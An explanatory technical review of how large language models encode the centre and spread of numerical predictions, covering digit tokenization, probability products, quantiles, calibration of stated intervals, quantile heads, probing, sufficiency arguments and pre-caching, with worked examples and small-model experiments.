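# How Language Models Encode Uncertainty About Numbers

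## How a language model produces a number and a distribution over numbers

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People use these models for numerical work, such as forecasting a time series or estimating a price. Given the series "12.1, 12.4, 12.2,", a model may write 12.3 next, but it might also write 12.2 or 12.5, and occasionally a number like 14 or 120. Each continuation has a probability, so the model defines a distribution over next numbers, with a centre near 12.3 and a certain width. The model writes its number in small pieces, one after another. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) examines whether the model's internal state already holds the centre and the width after it has read the last comma and before it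 writes a digit, using models that had not been retrained for this purpose.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model reads any text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, recounts the pairs, and repeats for a set number of rounds. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc", where the first pair merged is "ab". Common words end up as one token each.

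This works less well for numbers, because how often a string occurs has little to do with place value. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can move every split (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*). Many developers have since set by hand how digits are split. The early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and the open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*).

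The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, the main model that Piskorz and colleagues studied, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model computes the next-token distribution from the last layer's hidden state at the final position. This distribution assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

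To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again, a process called autoregressive sampling. At the comma after "12.2", the last layer's hidden state therefore directly determines only the distribution of the next token. In a model with one token per digit, that is mostly a distribution over first digits, and for this series nearly all the probability will be on "1". A "1" is equally compatible with 12.1, 12.9 and 1,200.

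### The probability of a whole number

The probability of a complete number is a product with one factor per token. Piskorz and colleagues spell out such a product for 123.4. For the shorter number 12.3 it reads:

p(12.3) = p(1) · p(2|1) · p(.|12) · p(3|12.)

Here p(3|12.) is the probability of the digit 3 once the model has written 12 and the decimal point, and every factor also depends on the prompt. For the series above, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to "1" as the first token, then 0.9 to "2", 0.98 to the decimal point and 0.3 to "3". The probability that the answer begins with 12.3 is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.25. This includes answers such as 12.35 and 12.38, so the probability of exactly 12.3 needs one more factor, for the comma that closes the number.

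That closing factor matters because the probability of a prefix is the total probability of all the numbers that start with it. The 0.95 on the first "1", for example, covers 1.9, 12.3 and 150. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) therefore put a terminal token after every value in the prompt. Without it, the product for "12" would also include the probability of numbers from 120 to 130 and from 1,200 to 1,300. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers in group dilemmas, similarly counts "2" as an answer only if the next token ends the text, so that its probability does not include that of "20".

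A number's order of magnitude, which matters most for its value, can therefore remain undetermined until after several digits. In an extreme case, Gruver and colleagues drop the decimal point and write every value at a fixed precision, so that with two decimals 1.23 becomes 123 and 12.3 becomes 1230. The two strings share their first three digits, so the value is near one if a comma comes next and near twelve if one more digit comes before the comma.

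Tokenization changes how early this happens. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of how groups of models reach agreement, calculates the probability of a two-digit answer from the token probabilities. For Qwen and Gemma models, the calculation takes two steps, p(d₁) · p(d₂|d₁), with a run of the model for each of the ten possible first digits. Llama's tokenizer has a token for every number from 00 to 99, so a single next-token distribution is the entire predictive distribution. Mistral's tokenizer puts a space before a number, so the first step reveals no digit. The question about the internal state matters only when a number takes several tokens, which is why Piskorz and colleagues chose a model that generates numbers one digit at a time.

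One can also remove the ambiguity by force. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, write every number with the same count of digits, leading zeros included. In a three-digit format 12 becomes 012, and the first digit now places the number within a tenth of the whole range. Intervals become easy: the probability that the answer lies between 440 and 449 is simply p(4) · p(4|4), since any third digit will do. For a threshold such as 237, the probability of a smaller answer splits into three parts:

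- the first digit is 0 or 1;
- the first digit is 2 and the second is 0, 1 or 2;
- the first two digits are 23 and the third is anything from 0 to 6.

The sum is exact and needs no sampling. A similar procedure finds the median. It picks the first digit at which the running total passes one half, then continues the search among the numbers that begin with that digit. Yan and colleagues fine-tune their models to answer in this format, and a model that has only seen ordinary text may well spread its probability differently when it has to use leading zeros. Even in this format, the median depends on next-digit distributions at several prefixes, and the state at the comma directly yields only the distribution of the first digit.

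### Centre and spread

Suppose a program samples ten continuations of the series and sorts them:

11.8, 12.0, 12.1, 12.2, 12.2, 12.3, 12.3, 12.4, 12.6, 14.1

The mean of the ten numbers is their sum divided by ten, 12.4. The median has half the sample on either side. Here it is 12.25, halfway between the fifth and sixth numbers. A quantile generalises the median to other fractions, so the 25% quantile has a quarter of the distribution below it. The 25% quantile here is 12.1, the middle of the lower five numbers, and the 75% quantile is 12.4, the middle of the upper five (software packages interpolate slightly differently). The distance between them, 0.3, is the interquartile range (IQR), a measure of spread.

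If the model misplaces one decimal point, so that the last draw is 141 instead of 14.1, the mean jumps to about 25, while the median and the IQR do not change. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, warn that a model that writes numbers digit by digit can have a minuscule chance of producing an arbitrarily large outlier even when the true distribution is bounded, and that such outliers easily sway the sample mean. They also note the standard result that the best single answer is the mean if answers are scored by squared error, the median if they are scored by absolute error, and the mode, the most probable value, if they are scored only as right or wrong.

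The greedy prediction is the number produced by taking the most probable token at every step, and it need not be the most probable number. For example, a model might spread 60% of its probability evenly over the numbers 10 to 19 and put the other 40% on 95. Greedy decoding picks "1" first and ends up with a number that has a probability of 6%, although 95 has 40%. The median of this distribution is 18, and the mean is 46.7, which is far from any number the model would produce. A study that reports finding "the prediction" in a hidden state has to specify whether it means the greedy prediction, the most probable number, the median or the mean.

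### Three meanings of uncertainty

Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for at least three quantities, and one can be high while another is low. The first is the spread of the model's predictive distribution, for instance its IQR. It depends only on the model and the prompt, so measuring it doesn't require the true answer. The second is the chance that the answer is wrong, which depends on the world. If a model puts 95% of its probability between 12.2 and 12.4 and the next value of the series turns out to be 15, its distribution was narrow but inaccurate. The third is the confidence expressed in words, as when a model's reply gives a range and calls it a 90% interval. The model generates those words as tokens too, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they match the digit probabilities.

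The intervals a model states often disagree with its token probabilities. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave models estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's stated 90% intervals contained the correct answer 63% of the time, while intervals the researchers built from its token probabilities contained it 85% of the time. For 99% intervals, the figures were 64% and 90%, so asking for higher confidence barely changed how often the stated intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but larger models' stated intervals also contain the correct answer less often than they should. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, the best result for stated 90% intervals was 79.1%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

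Token probabilities are not always the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reach opposite conclusions and finds that which method is better can depend on how one measures, even for identical answers. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with human behaviour, the distribution a model described in words tended to be closer to the human distribution than the one obtained by prompting it repeatedly.

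The question about hidden states concerns the spread of the model's own predictive distribution. A hidden state could contain an accurate summary of that distribution even if the distribution is a poor forecast.

### Sampling and digit probabilities

The simplest way to obtain the distribution is to sample many numbers. LLMTime, the forecasting method of Gruver and colleagues, draws about 20 continuations and uses their median as the forecast and their quantiles as its range. Requeima and colleagues draw 50 samples per point, and Piskorz and colleagues draw 100. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, each sample of "12.3," takes five tokens, including the final comma, so 100 samples take 500 tokens.

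The result is still rough in the tails. Only two or three of a hundred draws lie above the 97.5% quantile, and the estimate of that quantile depends on them. Sampling settings also affect the distribution. Piskorz and colleagues use a common "top-p" setting of 0.95, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and drops the rest. This removes rare digits, so the sampled distribution will usually be somewhat narrower than the one the raw probabilities define.

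The alternative is to compute with the probabilities themselves. LLMTime treats a string of digits as the address of a bin. With n digits after the decimal point each bin is 10⁻ⁿ wide, and dividing the bin's probability by its width gives a density, as if the probability lay evenly across the bin. In logarithms:

log density = log p(bin) + n · log 10

In an example from Requeima and colleagues, the probability that y lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is p(1) · p(.|1) · p(0|1.), because every number in that range starts with "1.0".

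These distributions can take almost any shape. Gruver and colleagues trained a small digit-by-digit model on 200 draws from each of several awkward distributions, including a mixture of two components and one with heavy tails, and it matched or beat standard density estimators. Requeima and colleagues showed that large pretrained models give useful distributions without further training. On 10 of 12 test functions, the open model Mixtral-8×7B assigned higher probability to the true values than a Gaussian process did, which is a standard statistical method for regression with error bars.

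A model can write the same value as 12 or as 12.0, and the probability of "12" plus a terminal token need not equal the probability that the value falls in the bin from 12 to 13. Requeima and colleagues acknowledge this and report only that the computed distribution closely matched the sampled one. Some probability also goes to tokens that are not numbers. *JoLT* (2025), which applies the method to tables, masks those tokens and then adds up the log probabilities of a given number's digits, all in one run of the model. The interfaces of commercial models return only a few top tokens. The study of group dilemmas had access to five per step, and it excluded from its full-distribution analyses every case where the valid answers among those five had a total probability below 90%.

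Each run of the model scores one candidate number, or one threshold in the fixed-width format. In both cases, the input includes the digits. Nobody has yet read anything from the state at the comma alone.

### Training the model to output a distribution

More recent work changes the model. Song and Bahri attach a small digit-by-digit decoder to an existing network and train it on numerical data. They describe its output as a histogram that becomes finer with each digit. With ten digit tokens, three steps cover a thousand bins, while a conventional output layer would need a thousand outputs.

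Other methods predict numbers without generating digits. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues replace the part of the model that outputs token probabilities with a head, a small output network that predicts 200 quantiles at once from the final hidden state. They train the whole model with the pinball loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates differently depending on the quantile. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit of underestimate and 0.1 per unit of overestimate. The average loss is lowest when 90% of true prices fall below the prediction, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

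Their version of Mistral-7B missed the price of Amazon products by 17% on average, while a separate quantile network that used fixed, untrained embeddings missed by 78%. This comparison is too loose to show that a model's vectors hold little information about a distribution until the model is trained to encode it. The fixed embeddings came from a different model, Qwen2-7B, and a simple lookup of similar products using the same embeddings missed by only 43%, so a good part of the error came from the quantile network.

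Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* that using a single hidden state forces the model to compress everything about the distribution into one vector. They append 99 learned tokens to the input, one per quantile, and a shared linear formula computes each quantile from the hidden state at its token. On Airbnb prices, with eight similar listings in the prompt, this change cut the relative width of the 90% intervals from 16.7 to 3.9 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 7.4 to 3.9 for one with 8 billion. But the larger model's average error stayed at about 26.6%, and its score for the distribution as a whole slipped from 0.48 to 0.47. Using one vector seems to have limited the larger model less than the interval widths suggest.

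These heads show what a model can learn to output, but not what the original model already encodes. Training changes the weights, and therefore the hidden states, so a summary that appears after training may not have existed before. The heads are also trained to predict prices and other real-world outcomes, which they can do well without capturing the distribution that the original model would have produced in digits.

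### Probes

A probe leaves the model as it is. In the standard description by Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher runs a trained model on many inputs, saves the hidden states from some layer, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict a chosen property from them. For the number series, the property would be the median or the IQR of the model's own samples. The steps are as follows:

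1. Collect thousands of series, run the model on each one, and save the hidden state at the last comma.
2. Sample many continuations of each series and compute their median.
3. Fit the probe on most of the series. A linear probe may only take a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant. Other probes are small neural networks.
4. Compare the probe's predictions with the sampled medians on series that it has not seen.

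A low error in step 4 means the probe can recover the median from the hidden state, but this is only impressive if the probe beats a simple baseline. For a series that hovers around 12, the average of the inputs is already a fair guess at the next number. Belinkov describes other checks, such as training the same probe on a randomised copy of the model, since even random features carry a surprising amount of information about the input. Another check is to shuffle the labels. A probe that still scores well on shuffled labels has memorised its training data, which flexible probes do more readily than linear ones.

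Researchers train a probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's success shows only that the hidden state correlates with the median. The model may not use that information when it generates digits. A flexible probe may even compute the median itself from information about the input series that remains in the hidden state.

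## What a hidden state must contain to predict the next number

A model computes its prediction from a hidden state, so that state must contain, in some form, everything the prediction depends on. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) state this as a proposition about networks that predict one item at a time. It implies that a perfect predictor's hidden state often has to contain both the centre and the spread of the next number's distribution when each item is a complete number, but it implies much less about the state's contents when each item is a single digit.

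### Predictive sufficiency

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the numbers so far. A function f turns them into a hidden state, and a function g turns the hidden state into a distribution over the next number:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = g(f(x₁, …, xₙ))

A summary s is a predictive sufficient statistic if it predicts the next item as well as the full data do:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁, …, xₙ))

When the model's predictions are exactly right, f meets this condition, because g has no other source of information. Such a model therefore cannot map two series to the same hidden state if their next numbers have different distributions.

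The proposition concerns exchangeable data, where the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. Such data behave like independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If g(f(·)) gives the correct prediction after any number of observations, then the hidden state f(x₁, …, xₙ) is also a sufficient statistic in the classical sense, meaning that it contains all the information in the data about θ. This follows because the hidden state is predictive sufficient, for the reason above, and a textbook theorem shows that predictive and classical sufficiency are equivalent for exchangeable data. Roughly, θ determines how the data behave in the long run, so a summary that determines every long-run prediction also determines what one should believe about θ.

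This intuition relies on predicting many future items, and predicting only the next one can require less information. Suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely before any tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% both after one head and one tail and after 50 heads and 50 tails. But the chance that the next two tosses both come up heads is 30% after the short sequence and 25% after the long one. A state that only has to predict one toss can store the 50% and discard the number of tosses.

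In the Gaussian case, one prediction is enough. Zhang and colleagues draw each series from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance, which themselves come from a prior. The correct prediction then depends on the series only through the count n, the mean x̄ and the sum of squared deviations S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², which gives the variance. With the prior settings they chose, the standard formulas yield a bell-shaped t distribution with 10 + n degrees of freedom, a figure that controls how heavy the tails are, and with

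centre = (1 + n·x̄) / (n + 1)

width² = b·(n + 2) / ((n + 1)(5 + n/2)), where b = 1 + S/2 + n(x̄ − 1)² / (2(n + 1))

For the series 2, 3, 4, the predicted distribution has its centre at 2.5 and a width of about 0.82. The centre is below the sample mean of 3 because the prior mean is 1 and three observations only partly outweigh it. The series 4, 2, 3 and 1.85, 3.58, 3.58 lead to the same prediction because they have the same count n, mean x̄ and sum of squared deviations S, up to rounding. These three figures can also be recovered from the distribution, since the tails determine n, the centre then determines x̄, and the width determines S. Any state from which a model computes this distribution must therefore contain all three.

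The proposition sets a minimum for the information in a hidden state but leaves its format open. The full series is also a sufficient statistic, so a hidden state that copied its inputs would meet this requirement. A state could also store the mean and variance in a scrambled form that no linear probe can read. The requirement depends on what the model outputs. A network that only has to give the best single guess under squared error needs the mean and can discard the variance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that always predicting the mean so far is optimal for their transformers' loss, which is why they also probed for the variance.

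Some data are not exchangeable, such as a series that switches between hidden regimes. A state that holds the current probability of each regime is enough to predict the next item in such a series. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

### When an average loses the spread

A transformer collects information about the past through attention. At each position it compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every earlier position, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values". Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out when this average is the best Bayesian estimate of the information the model needs. The assumptions are strong:

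- The information comes from a single earlier position, and the model doesn't know which.
- The query follows a normal distribution around that position's key, with a variance tied to the length of the key vector.
- The prior probabilities of the positions cancel out any differences in the size of their keys.
- Each value vector equals the expected information from its position.

Under these assumptions, attention computes a posterior mean, which minimises squared error but is not necessarily a predictive sufficient statistic. In Chedid's example, the values −1 and 1 are equally probable and average to 0. Two zeros also average to 0, so the average loses the spread. In principle, attention could preserve the spread if each value vector carried both x and x². The averages would then give the mean and the mean square, and the variance is the mean square minus the squared mean.

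Chedid also uses an established formula to split a model's excess loss, the amount by which its predictions fall short of the best possible ones, into a part due to information missing from the state and a part due to errors in using the state. Suppose two equally common contexts have next-token probabilities of 90/10 and 10/90, and the model maps both to the same state. The best prediction from that state is 50/50, which has an average excess loss of 0.368 nats (a unit of information). If the model instead predicts 60/40, the excess loss rises by another 0.020. Better use of the state can remove only the 0.020. The paper contains no measurements on trained models, and Chedid stresses that real attention heads need not satisfy the assumptions.

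### Digits instead of whole numbers

In the proposition, g outputs a distribution over the whole next number, but in a language model it outputs a distribution over only the next token. The model can work out later digits after it has written the first, because attention at each new position can read the entire series again.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) make the same point in general terms in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They define a belief state more broadly, as a summary from which one can predict the whole future sequence, and note that accurate next-token prediction does not guarantee that a transformer forms one. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) appears to contradict this. It credits Shai and colleagues with showing that transformers that minimise next-token loss must represent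 the distribution over the entire future.

The two claims are compatible if the second refers to the hidden states at all positions together. Those states must contain enough information to predict every later token, because the model computes its predictions only from them. This requirement is weak, because the states include those at the input digits, from which the model can recover the series. The requirement does not apply to the single vector at the last comma.

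Teoh and colleagues prove that a hidden state must contain the whole predictive distribution for the next number if the state at each position, combined with the next token, is enough to predict the state at the following position. For example, the state at the comma before a number, combined with a first digit of "1", determines the next state, which gives the distribution of the second digit, and so on to the end of the number. Teoh and colleagues add a training objective to give states this property, but standard language models are trained without it.

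Information about the later digits is even less useful in the last layer's output at the comma. The model uses that output only to compute the next-token distribution. When it processes later positions, it uses the outputs of the lower layers at the comma. The last layer's output can still contain information about later digits, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and some information from earlier layers remains.

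### Two models with the same first digit

Suppose model A answers 49 or 50 with equal probability, and model B answers 40 or 59 with equal probability. Both write one digit per token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 4 or 5, 50% each | 4 or 5, 50% each |
| Second digit after a 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Second digit after a 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Mean | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 9.5 |

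The last hidden state before the number could be identical in the two models, although B's standard deviation is nineteen times as large.

The law of total variance shows where the difference lies. With Y for the number and D for its first digit,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(Y | D)]

Var(E[Y | D]) is the variance between the average answers for each first digit, and E[Var(Y | D)] is the average variance that remains once the first digit is written. In both models the first digit determines the second, so E[Var(Y | D)] is zero and all the variance is between first digits, 0.25 in A and 90.25 in B. Calculating that variance requires more than the probabilities of the first digit. It also requires the average answers after a 4 and after a 5, which depend on the second digit.

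A different split separates what the first-digit probabilities do reveal. Write Y = 10D + R, where R is the second digit:

Var(Y) = 100·Var(D) + Var(R) + 20·Cov(D, R)

The variance of the number is 25 + 20.25 − 45 = 0.25 for A and 25 + 20.25 + 45 = 90.25 for B. Only the 25 comes from the first-digit distribution. The covariance is negative for A, where a higher first digit goes with a lower second digit, and positive for B, where it goes with a higher one.

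The standard deviation of a single digit is at most 4.5, so for two-digit numbers the standard deviation of Y is always within 4.5 of ten times the standard deviation of D. In the example, ten times the standard deviation of D is 5, so the standard deviation of Y must be between 0.5 and 9.5, and A and B are at those two limits. The mean of Y can be anywhere from 45 to 54.

The bound is informative for a wide distribution. If all nine first digits are equally likely, the standard deviation must be between 21.3 and 30.3, so the state at the comma already determines the spread fairly well. If the first digit is certain, the standard deviation can be anything from 0 to 4.5. These ranges are eleven times as wide for three-digit numbers. If the length can vary, the first digit gives almost no information about either the mean or the spread.

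### Three-digit tokens

If a tokenizer has a separate token for every number up to 999, A and B already differ in the next-token distribution, because 49, 50, 40 and 59 are four different tokens. Longer numbers take several tokens. For example, a tokenizer that groups digits from the left splits 49500 into 495 and 00. If the answer is known to have five digits, the first token narrows it to a range of 100, whereas a first digit would narrow it only to a range of 10,000.

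When numbers have decimals, the first token may reflect only part of their spread. The ten sampled continuations of the series near 12 had a variance of 0.364. If each token holds one digit, all ten begin with "1", so none of the variance is between first tokens. If a token can hold up to three digits, the first token is 11, 12 or 14, and 0.340 of the variance is between first tokens, mostly because of one outlier at 14.1. But the interquartile range runs from 12.1 to 12.4, so both ends share the first token "12", and the width depends on digits the model has not yet generated.

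An experiment on addition is consistent with this. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, gave three models 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers and trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden states just before the model wrote the answer. In Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, the probes recovered all three digits with high accuracy. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, the probes recovered the first digit well, the middle digit less well, and the last digit with less than 24% accuracy in every layer.

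When a model adds two numbers, it needs the middle digits immediately because the first digit of the answer depends on whether they produce a carry. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look ahead exactly one digit and guess when the middle digits add up to 9, since the carry then depends on the last digits. This rule gives the correct first digit 97.4% of the time, while Gemma was correct 97.1% of the time and Mistral 94.6%. Both models seem to have computed little beyond what they needed to predict the next token, even though the last digits were in the prompt. However, these sums have a single correct answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a hidden state holds a distribution.

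### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model may still compute something at the comma that only becomes useful later. During training, an error at a later token also changes the computation at earlier positions, because the later token draws on their hidden states. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features to help with later tokens, even though they do not help with the next one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

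To tell them apart, the researchers trained "myopic" models. These are trained as usual, except that errors at later tokens cannot change how the model computes earlier hidden states. This removes the incentive for pre-caching, so the performance gap between a normal and a myopic model measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that depends on computing values before they are needed. At random positions, a small two-layer transformer had to apply a sine function to each of the ten previous inputs and output the sum. This is hard to do all at once but easy if the model already computed each sine when it read the input. When 30% of positions required the sum, the normal model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Linear probes detected the sine of the current input in the normal model's first layer, where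 it had no immediate use, and some of it remained in the final layer.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A normally trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28, against 3.40 for the myopic version. A version that could not see earlier tokens reached 5.33, so pre-caching accounted for only about 6% of the benefit of context. But the difference grew with size in the Pythia models, up to the largest one tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in Llama-2-7B.

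Predicting numbers may also require more pre-caching than predicting prose. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture on multiplication, with one token per digit and the last digit first. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the normal model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. However, multiplication requires many intermediate results, while forecasting the next value in a series may require few.

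Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where the feature is useful, it may also compute it where it isn't. In a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, they estimated how much each route had contributed to the model's representation of squares with no bearing on the next move. The 95% interval for the direct route, learning from the immediate next move, included zero (−4.7 to 2.7). The intervals for pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) were both above zero. Circuit sharing could matter for numbers too, because a model that computes the width of a distribution to choose a second or third digit may also compute it at the comma.

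Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories, and myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This increase is far larger than the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, so the importance of pre-caching must depend on more than model size.

Their test on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. They removed individual features from the hidden states and measured whether this mainly changed the next token or later ones. They also fitted linear maps that predict tokens several positions ahead. These maps relied more on features that mainly affected the next token than on features that mainly affected later ones. A linear probe's success at predicting later tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model computed anything specifically for them.

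### How far ahead the information reaches

How far ahead hidden states carry information about later tokens depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models of about the size of GPT-2 on several tasks. They compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt into a short code, did the same for the final hidden state that produced each later token, and measured how much information the codes shared. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On a task that required finding a path through a graph, it stayed high, and with short paths the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first.

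Some graphs had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy path. On short paths, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model did not write as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. This is relevant to numbers because most of the answers in a distribution are ones the model will not write. But the codes cover the prompt's hidden states at every position, so the information may not have been in the state just before the answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also caution that only comparisons within a task are meaningful, because the absolute values depend on how they compressed the states.

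Studies of single hidden states report shorter distances. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether the last layer's state during step-by-step reasoning could predict later tokens. Except in highly regular tasks, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time only for the next two steps. That standard would be too lenient for digits, since five random guesses out of ten digits include the correct one half the time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that predicted tokens up to four positions ahead in some layers, and another study in which the line break between two paragraphs already carried information about the second paragraph's topic. A comma between two numbers is a similar separator.

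*Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats detecting a signal with a probe as weaker evidence than finding a site where changing the hidden state changes the later output, because a probe shows only a correlation.

### Required and optional information

For the series "12.1, 12.4, 12.2,", a model with one-digit tokens must have a state at the comma that puts nearly all the probability on "1". That state doesn't have to determine the median (12.25) or IQR (0.3) of the prediction for the next number. With three-digit tokens, the state must also determine the probabilities of 11, 12 and 14, but it still needs little information about the IQR. The state must determine every summary statistic only when the whole answer fits in one token.

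Breadcrumbs are a reason to expect a hidden state to contain some of the optional information anyway. A number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 16% chance of beginning with a 5, and so does one drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 2. The first-digit probabilities therefore determine a combination of centre and spread, but not the value of either. An obvious way to calculate the 16% is to estimate the centre and spread first, and a model that does this would have both in its middle layers as by-products. A model could also learn to estimate the probability directly from the digits in the series.

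Probing can distinguish these possibilities if the prompts have the same first-token distribution but different spreads, as with models A and B. On ordinary prompts, a probe could predict part of the spread from the first-digit probabilities alone.

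## Experiments on small models trained on known distributions

Researchers who generate a model's training data themselves can check a decoded mean or width against the exact value. For example, if every series comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from a known prior, Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of the next number after any series. With a pretrained model, researchers can check a decoded median only against a sample of the model's own outputs, which is noisy, or against the number that actually came next, which is a single draw.

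Such experiments can also rule out memorisation. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call them "Bayesian wind tunnels" in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. In one of their tasks, a model has to infer a one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols from examples in the prompt. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, and training covers a tiny fraction of them, so a model that predicts well on a new mapping must have inferred it from the examples.

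### Recovering the mean and the variance

Zhang and colleagues used data of this kind to test their proposition that a perfect predictor's hidden state must be a sufficient statistic. Their transformers had three layers and hidden states of 128 entries. To generate each series, they drew a precision (one divided by the variance) from a gamma distribution, then a mean from a normal distribution centred on 1, and then 500 numbers from the normal distribution with that mean and precision. They trained the transformer on 10,000 series, fitted the probes on 3,000 others and tested the probes on another 1,000.

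A linear probe on the last hidden state recovered both the mean and the precision. Probes also recovered the mean in two simpler processes, coin tosses and exponentially distributed numbers. The results held on shifted data, which in the normal case meant that the typical mean moved from 1 to 5 and the average variance from 0.25 to 1. A model that had only learned which means were common in training would probably have failed on the shifted data. The paper plots the fit but gives no error values, so the probes' accuracy is hard to compare with that in other studies.

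Zhang and colleagues also probed for higher moments of the posterior distribution, which are averages of cubes and fourth powers. Linear probes were less accurate for these, and a probe with one hidden layer did better. This doesn't show that the hidden state stores the higher moments, because the nonlinear probe may be computing them from simpler quantities. For a normal distribution, for instance, it can compute the third moment, μ³ + 3μσ², from the mean μ and the variance σ².

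The hidden state has 128 entries, enough to store ten numbers, so it might have held a copy of the series. To test this, the researchers trained probes to recover each of the first ten numbers from the hidden state at the tenth. The probes recovered the tenth number perfectly and the other nine only roughly. Rough estimates would be possible even if the state stored only the mean, because each number in a series is correlated with its mean. The same state gave accurate values for the mean and standard deviation of all ten numbers, so it seems to have stored this summary in a more accessible form than the first nine numbers, if it stored those at all.

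It is less clear why the state held the variance, since outputting the mean was enough to minimize the training loss. Zhang and colleagues take its presence as evidence that the transformer infers sufficient statistics, but their proposition doesn't explain why a model that outputs a single guess would keep the variance.

The variance could instead be a by-product of attention averaging nonlinear functions of the inputs, such as x². These averages depend on the inputs' spread, so a linear probe might recover the variance even from an untrained network. The paper doesn't report probing an untrained copy, which would test this. Under the prior, a series centred far from 1 also probably has a high variance, so the mean alone gives a probe some information about the variance.

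### Summaries that change with each token

The same researchers trained transformers on a hidden Markov model with four regimes and 64 tokens. This process switches at random between the unobserved regimes and emits a token from the current one. Predicting token n+1 requires the probability of each regime at that position given the first n tokens. The researchers compared how well probes recovered these probabilities and two related targets from the hidden state just before or just after the model read token n+1. The percentages are probe accuracies.

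| Target at position n+1 | State before token n+1 | State after token n+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime probabilities given the first n tokens | 90.8% | 66.6% |
| Regime probabilities given the first n+1 tokens | 53.2% | 86.5% |
| Regime on the most likely path | 59.8% | 80.8% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference between 90.8% and 59.8% as evidence that the state holds what prediction requires, not just any related quantity. But much of the difference arises because the most likely path depends on the whole sequence, including tokens the model has not yet read. Accuracy rises from 59.8% to 80.8% one token later.

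The drop from 90.8% to 66.6% in the first row is more relevant to numbers. Once the model has read token n+1, its earlier forecast for that position is much harder to recover. If language models behave the same way, a probe for the distribution of the next number should use the state just before that number begins.

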